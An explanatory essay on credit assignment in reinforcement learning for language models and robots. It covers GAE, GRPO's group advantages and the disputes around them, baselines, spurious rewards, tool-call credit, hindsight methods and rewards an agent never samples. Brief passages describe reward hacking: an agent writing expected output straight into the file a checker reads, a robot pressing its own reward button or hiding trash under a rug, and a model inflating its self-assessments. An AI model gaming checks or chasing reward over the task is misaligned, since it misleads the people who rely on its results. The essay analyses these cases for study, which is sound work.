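The engineer sets $\lambda$ (lambda) between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, only the current TD error remains. At $\lambda = 1$, each later prediction is added once and subtracted once, which leaves $G_t - V(s_t)$. The critic then serves only as a baseline, so its errors can't bias the update.

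Suppose the robot sees a wrapper (value 0.5), picks it up (0.7), carries it to the can (0.9) and lets go. If the wrapper lands in the can, the three TD errors are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If it bounces off the rim and the run ends with no reward, the last one is −0.9. Picking up the wrapper then gets the following credit:

| $\lambda$ | Wrapper lands in the can | Wrapper bounces off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
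| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the bounce lowers the credit for picking up the wrapper, even though the pickup was fine, and this noise averages out only over many runs. At $\lambda = 0$, the bounce doesn't affect the pickup's credit, but that credit is only as good as the critic's estimate that holding a wrapper is worth 0.7. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, which introduced the method in 2015, describes this as accepting some bias in exchange for much less variance. PPO normally uses the resulting advantage estimate as its multiplier. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) does the same but replaces the rewards used to compute the estimate.

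### Comparing answers within a group

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to save the cost of training a critic, uses the group's average reward as its baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, so answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}.$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each of them gets only +0.38, and the single wrong answer gets −2.65. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 in both groups, but its advantage is seven times as large when it is the only correct one.

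If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. In practice, programs add a small constant to the standard deviation, so the advantages are 0. *AgentMath* (2025) does this when training a model that uses tools for mathematics. The advantages are also 0 if all eight answers are wrong, so in both cases the answers have no effect on the model.

All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so a false start that the model later corrected gets the same +2.65 as the step that solved the problem, which can also cause harm.

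The group mean includes the reward of the answer being evaluated, so it breaks the rule that a baseline can't depend on the action. This is harmless, unlike dividing by the standard deviation. Murphy shows that subtracting the group mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the *other* answers, up to a constant factor. With eight answers the factor is 7/8, which slightly reduces the step size.

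### The dispute over the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that GRPO's formula contains two biases. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. GRPO also divides each answer's total update by its length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. This favors longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are right. All five open-source PPO programs that Liu and colleagues list had the same length bias.

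Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes GRPO's divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation of rewards. In tests on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, GRPO's answers kept getting longer even after the reward had stopped improving much. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. This is good evidence against dividing by length, but weaker evidence about dividing by the standard deviation, because the experiment removed both at once.

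Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what the standard deviation does when rewards are right-or-wrong. Leaving aside clipping and the length division, suppose $k$ of $n$ answers are correct. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers, and $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the wrong ones. GRPO's update for that question is exactly

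$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. (Here it is a number, not the sigmoid function.) The difference in brackets points from what the wrong answers had in common to what the correct ones had in common. Without the division, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Factor in GRPO | Factor without the division |
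|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The division narrows the gap between even and lopsided groups but doesn't reverse it. The table shows that an even split still has the largest factor, although the one answer that differs from the rest in a lopsided group does get a large advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore goes too far when it claims that the division makes GRPO respond most strongly to questions that are almost decided.

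The division does change what the training algorithm maximizes, though. With large groups and no division, the average update follows the gradient of the success rate $p$. With the division, it follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which weights a small gain in $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That weight is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 4.6 for one it gets right 5% or 95% of the time. Using solve rates for 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick estimate that the division raises the share of the total gradient from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

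Whether this is a flaw depends on what the engineer wants. Bay and Yearick ran GRPO on 6,000 simulated questions, each with its own single weight. Performance on the hardest ones improved with the division but stalled without it. A real model uses the same weights for many questions, so the result may not carry over. But it's a reason to doubt the name "Done Right" where it implies that the division is simply a mistake.

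Murphy raises a different worry, that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make the gradients unstable. This can happen with graded rewards, but not with eight right-or-wrong rewards, whose smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33. If four answers score 0.50 and four score 0.51, the division turns the difference into advantages of −1 and +1, as if half had failed and half had succeeded.

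*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the group mean as well. If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight will contain no correct answer and produce no update. Any mixed group has a mean of at least 0.125, so a correct answer gets at most 0.875 before the division, although its advantage over the model's true average is 0.95. On very easy questions, wrong answers get too small a penalty for the same reason. The division doesn't fix this. With the exact mean and standard deviation, a correct answer to the hard question would get about 4.36, but GRPO gives it at most 2.65.

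Yang and colleagues' result concerns only the mixed groups. As they note, it is consistent with the baseline proof, which averages over all groups, including those with no update. They adjust the advantages with a running estimate of each question's difficulty for the current model and report better scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math would be all right or all wrong, and the answers in those groups would have no effect on the model's weights. DAPO discards such groups and samples more. Larger groups also help, but a question that the model solves 5% of the time needs about 69 answers per group before the average update comes within 5% of the size it would have in a very large group. A question that it solves half the time needs about 11.

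### Early commitment

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that one baseline can work better than another even when their updates are equally noisy. Baselines are usually justified as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update, but that doesn't explain this difference.

For any policy, one baseline minimizes the variance of the update, and raising or lowering it by the same amount increases the variance equally. Chung and colleagues used this to compare pairs of baselines with the same average update and the same variance. They ran each baseline 15 times on a bandit with three arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that picked the worst arm about 88% of the time. With the baseline 0.5 below the minimum-variance one, the policy quickly settled on a single arm, which in some runs was the arm that pays 0.7. With the baseline 0.5 above,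 the policy ended at the best arm in every run, though sometimes slowly. With the minimum-variance baseline, the policy missed the best arm in some runs, while with the value function as the baseline it reached the best arm in all of them.

The reason is a feedback loop. When the baseline is below every reward, any arm the policy samples becomes more likely, so the policy samples it more often and its probability rises further. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behavior. With the arms whose rewards are 10 and 11, and no baseline, one unlucky draw of the worse arm can start the loop by lowering the better arm's probability from 0.5 to 0.4875. When the baseline is high, most samples make the chosen arm less likely, and the policy keeps trying the others.

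The update depends only on the difference between reward and baseline, so adding a constant to every reward in a bandit has the same effect as lowering the baseline by that constant. Raising the rewards of two arms from 1 and 0 to 101 and 100 doesn't change which arm is better, but without a baseline, it makes it much easier for the policy to get stuck on the worse one.

Chung and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid of four rooms, where the best goal was in the farthest room and two lesser goals were on the way. Policies trained with low baselines became nearly deterministic sooner and earned less reward. With the lowest baseline, they settled on behavior that reached no goal.

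Most of this work uses the *natural policy gradient*, which in a bandit divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so it takes very large steps after rare actions. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary policy gradient eventually finds the better arm of a two-armed bandit, but in their experiments the policy could still stay near the worse arm for a long time when the baseline was too low. These results are not measurements of large language models, since the theory covers bandits and the grid is tiny.

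*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why the value function works well as a baseline. Without a baseline, the natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling permanently on a suboptimal action, even when rewards contain no noise. With the value function as the baseline, it provably reaches the best policy with probability 1, given a suitable step size. When rewards are noisy, that step size depends on the true average rewards, which a real program would have to estimate. The variance of the updates has no upper limit in either case, so lower variance can't explain the improvement.

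Using the value function as the baseline limits how strongly updates can push the policy towards one action. At the start of the three-armed test, the policy's average reward is about 0.09, so the arm that pays 0.7 has an advantage of 0.61 and gains probability. If the policy comes to pick that arm almost every time, the average rises towards 0.7, and each further reward of 0.7 strengthens the arm less. The arm that pays 1 still has an advantage of about 0.3 whenever the policy tries it. Mei and colleagues show that, without a baseline, repeatedly sampling the same action can shrink the other actions' probabilities exponentially. With the value function as the baseline, those probabilities shrink no faster than about $1/t$ after $t$ updates, slowly enough that the policy keeps sampling every action.

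## How chance and correlation misplace credit

A policy-gradient update credits every action that came before a reward, including actions that did not help cause it. *Chance credit* goes to an irrelevant action that happened to occur in a rewarded run. *Correlational credit* goes to a feature, such as a blue wall, that accompanied reward throughout training. More data of the same kind averages out chance credit but not correlational credit.

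### An irrelevant whistle

Suppose the robot can whistle before it drops a wrapper, and the whistle has no effect on anything. The robot whistles half the time, and half of its wrappers land in the can. With a baseline of 0.5, a wrapper that lands gives a multiplier of +0.5 and a miss gives −0.5. The program collects ten runs and adds up their updates with a step size of 0.4. The logit for whistling changes as follows:

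| What happened | Runs | Change per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistled, wrapper landed | 4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Whistled, wrapper missed | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Silent, wrapper landed | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Silent, wrapper missed | 3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| All runs | 10 | | +0.4 |

The robot happened to do better when it whistled, so the probability of whistling rises from 0.5 to about 0.60. Each run is equally likely to push the logit up or down, and about a third of batches of ten would move it at least this far in either direction.

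The multiplier has the same average whether or not the robot whistles, so it cancels as a baseline does and the average update is zero. This average is zero at every whistle probability, so nothing pulls the probability back to 0.5 after a lucky batch, and the logit drifts randomly. If the probabilities stayed at 0.5, the average push per run would typically be about 0.03 over ten runs and 0.003 over a thousand, while the sum of the pushes would grow from about 0.3 to about 3. Engineers keep the sum small with small steps and large batches.

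Early luck also affects which data the program collects next. If a lucky streak raises the probability of whistling to 99%, only about one run in a hundred will be silent. If whistling slightly drains the battery, the program will have very few silent runs to compare with the whistling ones.

### Why more data doesn't help with the wall

As the earlier example with three inputs showed, more runs can't separate the weights for trash and a blue wall if the two always appear together. The policy draws its actions at random, but not its observations. In the same situation, the robot sometimes whistles and sometimes doesn't, so training includes a randomized experiment on whistling but not on wall color. With enough runs, the policy gradient measures the effect of an *action* on the return, but the credit for that action still goes to every active input that influenced it, including inputs that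 only happened to be present.

Actions can lose this protection. If the robot whistles whenever it lowers a wrapper carefully, it never makes a careful drop in silence, so the whistle shares the credit for the care. Data from another agent can also mislead. Zhang gives a minimal case with a hidden coin flip, an action that always matches the coin, and a reward that is always 1. In one possible world, action 1 always earns the reward and action 0 earns it only when it matches the coin. In another, the two actions swap roles. Choosing action 1 over action 0 is worth +½ on average in the first world and −½ in the second, yet both worlds produce the same log. A policy that draws its own actions without seeing the coin would sometimes fail to match it, and the rewards from those mismatches would reveal which world it was in.

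### Superstition in pigeons

Behavior like the whistle is often called superstition, after B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *"Superstition" in the Pigeon*. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a hopper offered food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed distinct habits. One turned counterclockwise between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner argued that the food strengthened whatever a bird happened to be doing when the food came. In his account, the bird was then more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feeding, so early chance credit shaped the later data.

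In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded what the birds did throughout each interval. Shortly before the food arrived, the birds mostly pecked. Their activities were more varied earlier in the interval, when no food was near. Pecking also took over in birds that had been doing something else when the first feedings came, which Skinner's account doesn't predict. Staddon and Simmelhag argued that the feeding schedule brought out behavior that pigeons already tend to show around food, and that accidental pairings explain much less than Skinner thought.

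### Language models trained on random rewards

A similar question arose in 2025, when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained language models with GRPO on mathematics problems but replaced the usual reward for a correct answer. One replacement gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. Another rewarded only answers that matched a known *wrong* label. A third rewarded any answer that put something in the box that the prompt asks for. Before training, the main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. Its accuracy then rose as follows:

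| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong label | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The gain from training on wrong labels seems to come from correlational credit. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward still goes to mostly sound reasoning. The reward also favors readable answers, because an unreadable answer can't match any label.

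A reward assigned by coin flip carries no information about the answer, so correlation can't explain a gain from training on it. Many of the rewarded answers were correct, but that can't explain a gain either, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and so penalizes correct answers as often as it reinforces them. Any gain must come from the training algorithm and from what the model could already do.

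Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while it reasons, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Without any training, making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Random and wrong-label rewards also had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

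### The explanation by clipping

Random rewards could favor a common behavior because of clipping, which stops updates from pushing an action's probability further once it has moved a set amount. The limit is typically 20% of the probability a token had when the model wrote the answers. Once the token's probability has risen by that much, it gets no further upward push, and once it has fallen by that much, it gets no further downward push. Updates can still push it back the other way.

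*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how clipping affects random pushes. A token with a probability of 0.5 has clipping limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly cancel. A token at 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability can reach 1.02, only the lower limit has an effect, and it pushes the probability up. Random pushes combined with clipping therefore tend to strengthen tokens that were already very likely.

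When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. Results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs improved by luck, which is roughly what chance credit should produce in a large network. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they make clipping their main explanation for the gains from random rewards and write that these gains don't reflect real improvements in capability.

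In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) take a different view of clipping. They derive limits on the size of its effect and conclude that it supplies no meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. The gains therefore still have no widely accepted mechanism.

### Memorized answers

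Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards mainly help the model retrieve answers it had already memorized. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

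Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, with a reward that depended on how close the answer was. The model improved steadily when the rewards were accurate and eventually outscored the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 scores are unreliable for Qwen models, but weaker evidence that memorization explains the whole effect. On the long arithmetic problems, typical token probabilities were near 0.5, where clipping has little net effect whether or not anything was memorized. The test therefore can't separate amplified memories from other amplified habits, such as writing code. The original results offer some support for Wu and colleagues. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, rewards other than the one for correct answers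 changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. But those problems are harder, which could also explain the small changes.

In the main reply to the memorization account, *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. Memorization is unlikely to explain the gains in a Llama model if it can hardly complete any of the test problems. However, their Llama results conflict with the earlier ones, and Oertell and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account by tracing memorization to particular layers of the network, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

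Researchers also dispute the starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model said to reason better should at least outperform the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to that level.

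### What shared credit does to tool calls

Chance credit becomes a bigger problem as runs get longer. If an agent makes thirty tool calls and then fails because of an arithmetic slip at the end, GRPO applies the same negative multiplier to all thirty calls as to the slip.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) adds up these multipliers over all tool-call tokens. It studies a version of GRPO that counts each run once per turn when averaging rewards. The total is then negative exactly when wrong runs contain more tool tokens per turn than correct ones. Suppose one correct run has two turns with 20 tool tokens each, and one wrong run has four turns with 30 each. Tokens in the correct run get a multiplier of +1.41, and those in the wrong run get −0.71. The total over the tool tokens is about −28, even if every call worked.

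Failed calls make this worse, because models tend to try again on the next turn. In a run that ends badly, each retry adds tokens with a negative multiplier, even if the retry succeeds. Averaging over all tokens then gives the longest runs the most weight, which turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. (This is a drawback of removing GRPO's division by answer length.) In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy first rose and then fell below that of a reference model without tools, and a growing share of tool calls failed to run.

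A negative total doesn't show that the average update makes tool calls rarer, though. Suppose that after a failed call the model has a 20% chance of success whatever it does, while the group's average is 50%, and leave aside the division by the standard deviation. Every action in that state then gets a multiplier of −0.3 on average. If the model retries 90% of the time, the retries get many small downward pushes and the alternatives get a few large ones, and these cancel:

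$$0.9 \times (-0.3)(0.1) + 0.1 \times (-0.3)(-0.9) = 0.$$

In a small batch the alternative may not appear at all, so the retry becomes less likely. This chance credit can do real damage, but it isn't a steady bias against retrying. It also fits the paper's observation that the rate of tool use stayed broadly stable while the quality of the calls declined.

The paper's remedy adds a constant to the multipliers of tool-call tokens whenever their average is negative. This constant depends on the action, so unlike a baseline it changes the average update, favoring tool calls whether or not they help. The remedy also compares the rewards of runs with and without tools on the same problem, and trains the model to reproduce tool calls from earlier correct runs. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 4.61 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights and by 3.61 points for the one with 3 billion.

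### Judging each step separately

Most remedies replace the shared multiplier with a separate one for each step. This can correct how much credit an action gets, but not how that credit is divided among the weights, because each step's multiplier is the same for every weight. So even an exact advantage wouldn't remove the credit the blue wall gets through correlation.

A critic reduces the credit assigned by chance by giving each step its own baseline. After the failed tool call, an accurate critic would predict 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the retry's average multiplier would be 0 instead of −0.3. But a critic also learns from correlations and can pass its errors to the actor.

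Critics for language models are also often poor. Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026), in *Let Credit Follow Computation*, found that a standard critic predicted its targets worse than a constant would. Their method, CompPO, builds the critic from the policy's own hidden states. It also adjusts how much credit from later tokens passes back through each token, passing more when the model's attention is concentrated on a few earlier tokens. Over five training runs, CompPO reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for GRPO. The new critic with a fixed adjustment reached 56.4%, so both parts seem to matter. The paper doesn't claim that attention identifies the token that caused a reward.

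A model's assessments of its own progress can also serve as rewards. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, had agents write a short assessment before each action, which the training program turned into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. On text-based household tasks, a Qwen model succeeded 86.7% of the time after ordinary GRPO, 91.4% when it wrote assessments that didn't affect its reward, and 96.9% when they did. The program added these rewards up over each run, so they distinguished better runs from worse ones rather than individual steps. They also created a new correlate of reward, since a model could increase its reward just by writing favorable assessments. Wang and colleagues phased out the extra reward before training ended so that it wouldn't bias the final policy.

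### Hindsight and counterfactuals

Another approach estimates whether an action made a difference to the outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, by Harutyunyan and colleagues (2019), trains a model to estimate $h(a \mid s, G)$, the probability that the agent had taken action $a$ in state $s$, given the return $G$ that followed. One version of the method uses this multiplier:

$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, G)}\right) G$$

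Half of all successful runs include a whistle, the same share as in all runs, so the ratio is 1 and the whistle gets no credit. Now suppose the robot lowers wrappers carefully half the time, and 80% of careful drops land compared with 20% of careless ones. Then 80% of successful drops were careful, so care gets a credit of $1 - 0.5/0.8 = 0.375$ after each success. Averaged over all careful drops, this is 0.3, which equals the advantage. Chance can also skew the estimate of $h$. In the ten runs above, four of the six successes included a whistle, so an estimate from those runs would still give the whistle a credit of 0.25.

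Mesnard and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), let the baseline use information from after the action. If a gust of wind blows the wrapper away, the baseline for that run can drop to 0, so the robot's actions aren't penalized for the miss. The average update stays correct as long as this information is independent of the action, given the state. In *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), Meulemans and colleagues point out that hindsight credit based on later states instead of returns can become about as noisy as REINFORCE. This happens if the whistle leaves any trace, such as a slightly lower battery, because the later state then reveals that the robot whistled. They avoid this by measuring how much an action contributes to the reward itself, or to the object that brings it.

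Li, Lee and Bareinboim go further and simulate the same run with some of its actions replaced, keeping the original chance outcomes wherever the simulated run still matches the real one. They test this in a task with two branches, where the reward of 1 or 0 depends on the last action in one branch and on a coin flip in the other. Among the methods they compare, only theirs and the ordinary advantage give the last action no credit on the coin-flip branch. Theirs also gives more credit to choosing the branch where the last action matters. Whether that is more accurate depends on what the credit is used for, because under a random policy the average reward is 0.5 on both branches. The method requires a way to simulate alternatives, and they tested it in small environments.

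Zhang describes the most direct test of a step's effect for language agents. The program restores the exact situation before the step, takes the step in some copies and an alternative in others, and continues both under the same rules. The average difference in outcome is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect. With enough copies, this reduces the credit a step gets by chance. It can also separate actions that always occur together, because the program can force a careful drop without a whistle. The test takes a lot of computation. Feeding the same text back into the model isn't enough, since that doesn't restore the files the agent has changed.

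### Tracing what the checker reads

*Credit Where It Matters* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit using the record of files that an agent reads and writes in a computer terminal. Its method, DepGPO, starts from the files and other resources that the checker inspects and works backwards. A command that writes a file gets credit for the share of its lines that the checker reads, or that a later command uses to produce something the checker reads. A command that only looks something up gets credit if a later useful command reuses its output, and it gets less the longer the chain between them. GRPO's advantage still determines whether the whole run counts as good or bad, and the traced credit determines each step's share of that advantage.

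In 51 successful reference solutions, a median of 57% of the commands were connected to what the checker read. Among the 18 solutions with at least five commands, the median was only 18%, so most of the commands that GRPO would reinforce in these longer solutions had no traceable effect on the result. DepGPO reduces this kind of chance credit without extra runs, but it can't help when every answer in a group gets the same reward, which happened in 61% of 1,376 groups of four.

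Tracing also does not distinguish doing the task from doing something that only correlates with it. If an agent skips the work and writes the expected output straight into the file that the checker inspects, DepGPO would give that command full credit, because its connection to the checked file is as direct as possible.

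## Rewards the agent never samples

A policy-gradient program learns only from runs that took place. If it records $N$ runs, $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, REINFORCE estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau_i).$$

A run that didn't occur has no term in this sum, so its reward can't affect the weights, however large it would have been.

Suppose two trash robots start with the same weights. Both get a reward of 1 for each piece of trash in the can, but one of them would also get 100 for pressing the reward button itself. As long as neither robot presses the button, the same runs produce the same updates. If the two programs also use the same random numbers, the robots choose the same actions in the next batch, and so on. Training could continue like this for months and produce identical networks, although the best policy for one robot is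 to press the button and the best policy for the other is to collect trash. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change this if the program computes the baseline from the same runs. (A critic can produce estimates for untried actions, but it too has only the recorded rewards to learn from.)

The *expected* gradient does differ between the two robots, because it averages over every run the policy could produce. The size of the difference depends on how likely the policy is to press the button.

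### One in a million

Suppose each action has its own logit $\theta_a$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi(a) = e^{\theta_a} / \sum_b e^{\theta_b}$. Raising $\theta_a$ slightly raises $\log \pi(a)$ at a rate of $1 - \pi(a)$ and lowers the log-probability of every other action at a rate of $\pi(a)$. Weighting these rates by each action's probability and advantage gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,A(a) - \pi(a) \sum_b \pi(b)\,A(b) = \pi(a)\,A(a).$$

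The sum over $b$ is zero because the policy's advantages average to zero. For a task with many states, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the same product multiplied by $d(s)/(1-\gamma)$, where $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state $s$. The gradient for an unlikely action in a rarely visited state therefore has two small factors, the action's probability and $d(s)$.

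An action with a probability of one in a million and an advantage of 100 contributes 0.0001. An action with a probability of one half and an advantage of 1 contributes 0.5, which is 5,000 times as much.

A program that samples usually doesn't get even the 0.0001. If the robot has one chance per episode to take the rare action, the probability that 100,000 episodes include it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

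or about 9.5%. It would take about 3 million episodes to raise this to 95%. One lucky sample may not be enough, either. With a single logit for taking the action or not, and a step size of 0.01, an advantage of 100 raises the logit by about 1. The probability of the action then rises from 1 in a million to 2.7 in a million.

### A sweep over every state

*Value iteration*, a classic planning method, has no such trouble with distant rewards. It starts with a complete model of the environment and, in each sweep, recomputes the value of every state:

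$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ and $s'$ are the reward and the next state that the model gives for action $a$. Nothing has to act in the world during a sweep.

Suppose the robot stands in a corridor, ten moves from a reward of 100 at the far end. Before each move, it can either continue or leave for a reward of 1, which ends the run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one sweep gives the last position a value of 100, the next sweep gives the position before it 90, and after ten sweeps the value reaches the start. A policy that continues or leaves with even odds has much lower action values:

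| Moves from the far end | Value after ten sweeps | Action value of continuing, with even odds afterwards | Action value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 4.89 | 1 |
| 8 | 47.8 | 1.19 | 1 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 0.89 | 1 |

At the start, even the exact policy gradient makes leaving more likely, because the robot will probably leave later anyway. Only one run in 1,024 reaches the end. Updates from those runs make the last few moves more likely, which makes continuing more valuable at earlier positions. But meanwhile, the robot becomes more likely to leave at the start, so successful runs become rarer.

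Turner illustrates this contrast with the example of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration would propagate the drug's reward back, state by state, to the agent's current state, and the agent would then cross the world to get it. People generally don't do this, and Turner argues that this is because their learning doesn't force them to try everything. Trying every action in the real world would soon destroy an AI, so theorems that assume complete exploration don't apply to real-world AIs.

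Even exact gradients, which need no sampling, don't guarantee that a policy will reach distant rewards in a practical amount of time. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proved that the softmax policy gradient can eventually reach the best policy with exact gradients and a suitable mix of starting states. But *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) showed that, in the worst case, the number of steps is the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, even if the policy starts with equal probabilities for all actions.

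Turner's contrast is less clear for agents that plan with a learned model. If the model predicts that the drug would be rewarding, the agent can seek it without having tried it. One reply to Turner raised this objection about a similar case, where an agent used to raspberries worth 1 could find a blueberry worth 100 in a maze.

### Does incomplete exploration favor the task?

If the robot never presses the button itself, training can't favor a policy that would press it over one that only collects trash. But Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Turner's essay that incomplete exploration could plausibly make an agent learn the task instead of reward only if the two coincide perfectly in training, which is an extremely strong condition. If the person can't see under the rug and presses the button when the robot sweeps trash there, training already includes runs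 that earn reward without completing the task, and the robot doesn't need unusual exploration to find them.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that reward may only need to match the task early in training. If reward tracks the task closely in the first few examples, the agent might come to want the completed task, the reward, or both, and Byrnes thought it hard to predict which. An agent that wants the task and understands its situation could then avoid cases where reward and the task diverge, much as a person avoids an addictive drug so they don't come to want it.

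Christiano's condition follows from the sum at the start of this section. Once the batch includes an episode where the agent sweeps trash under the rug, rewarding the button press and rewarding clean floors give different updates. Rewarding the button press strengthens that behavior, which is still far from a general preference for reward. Byrnes's argument applies only to an agent that can foresee what training will do to it. A weaker version requires no foresight, since the bandit experiments with low baselines showed that early rewards can make a policy stop trying the alternatives. Neither argument establishes how often an agent would learn to pursue the task rather than reward.

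### How an untried action becomes likely

Four things can bring an unsampled reward within reach, and all of them work by changing which runs occur.

Generalization can raise the probability of an action the agent has never sampled. If the robot earns rewards for pressing elevator buttons, updates to shared weights may also make it more likely to press the reward button. Raising that action's logit by 10 would increase its probability from one in a million to about 2.2%, or about 2,200 presses in 100,000 episodes. The reward of 100 doesn't affect the updates until the first press, so the two robots in the earlier example stay identical until then.

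Engineers can also reward exploration directly, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states or for keeping the action probabilities spread out. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* analyzes a penalty that stops the logits from growing too large, so that the policy keeps trying every action. Such methods work better for single actions than for long sequences. If the robot has ten actions and acts at random 10% of the time, each action has a probability of at least 1%, but the guaranteed probability of a particular sequence of ten actions is only $10^{-20}$.

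Demonstrations can supply the whole sequence, since imitation learning raises the probability of each demonstrated action without using any reward.

Pretraining on text lets language models earn rewards they would otherwise almost never reach. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof and be rewarded for it, but a pretrained model sometimes does. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) counted keywords associated with complex reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to AIME problems. The keywords were present before reinforcement learning, which made them more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this starting point a double-edged sword. It makes reward reachable, but most answers far from what the model would normally write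 are nonsense and earn nothing, so training tends to stay close to the original behavior.

### Beyond the base model

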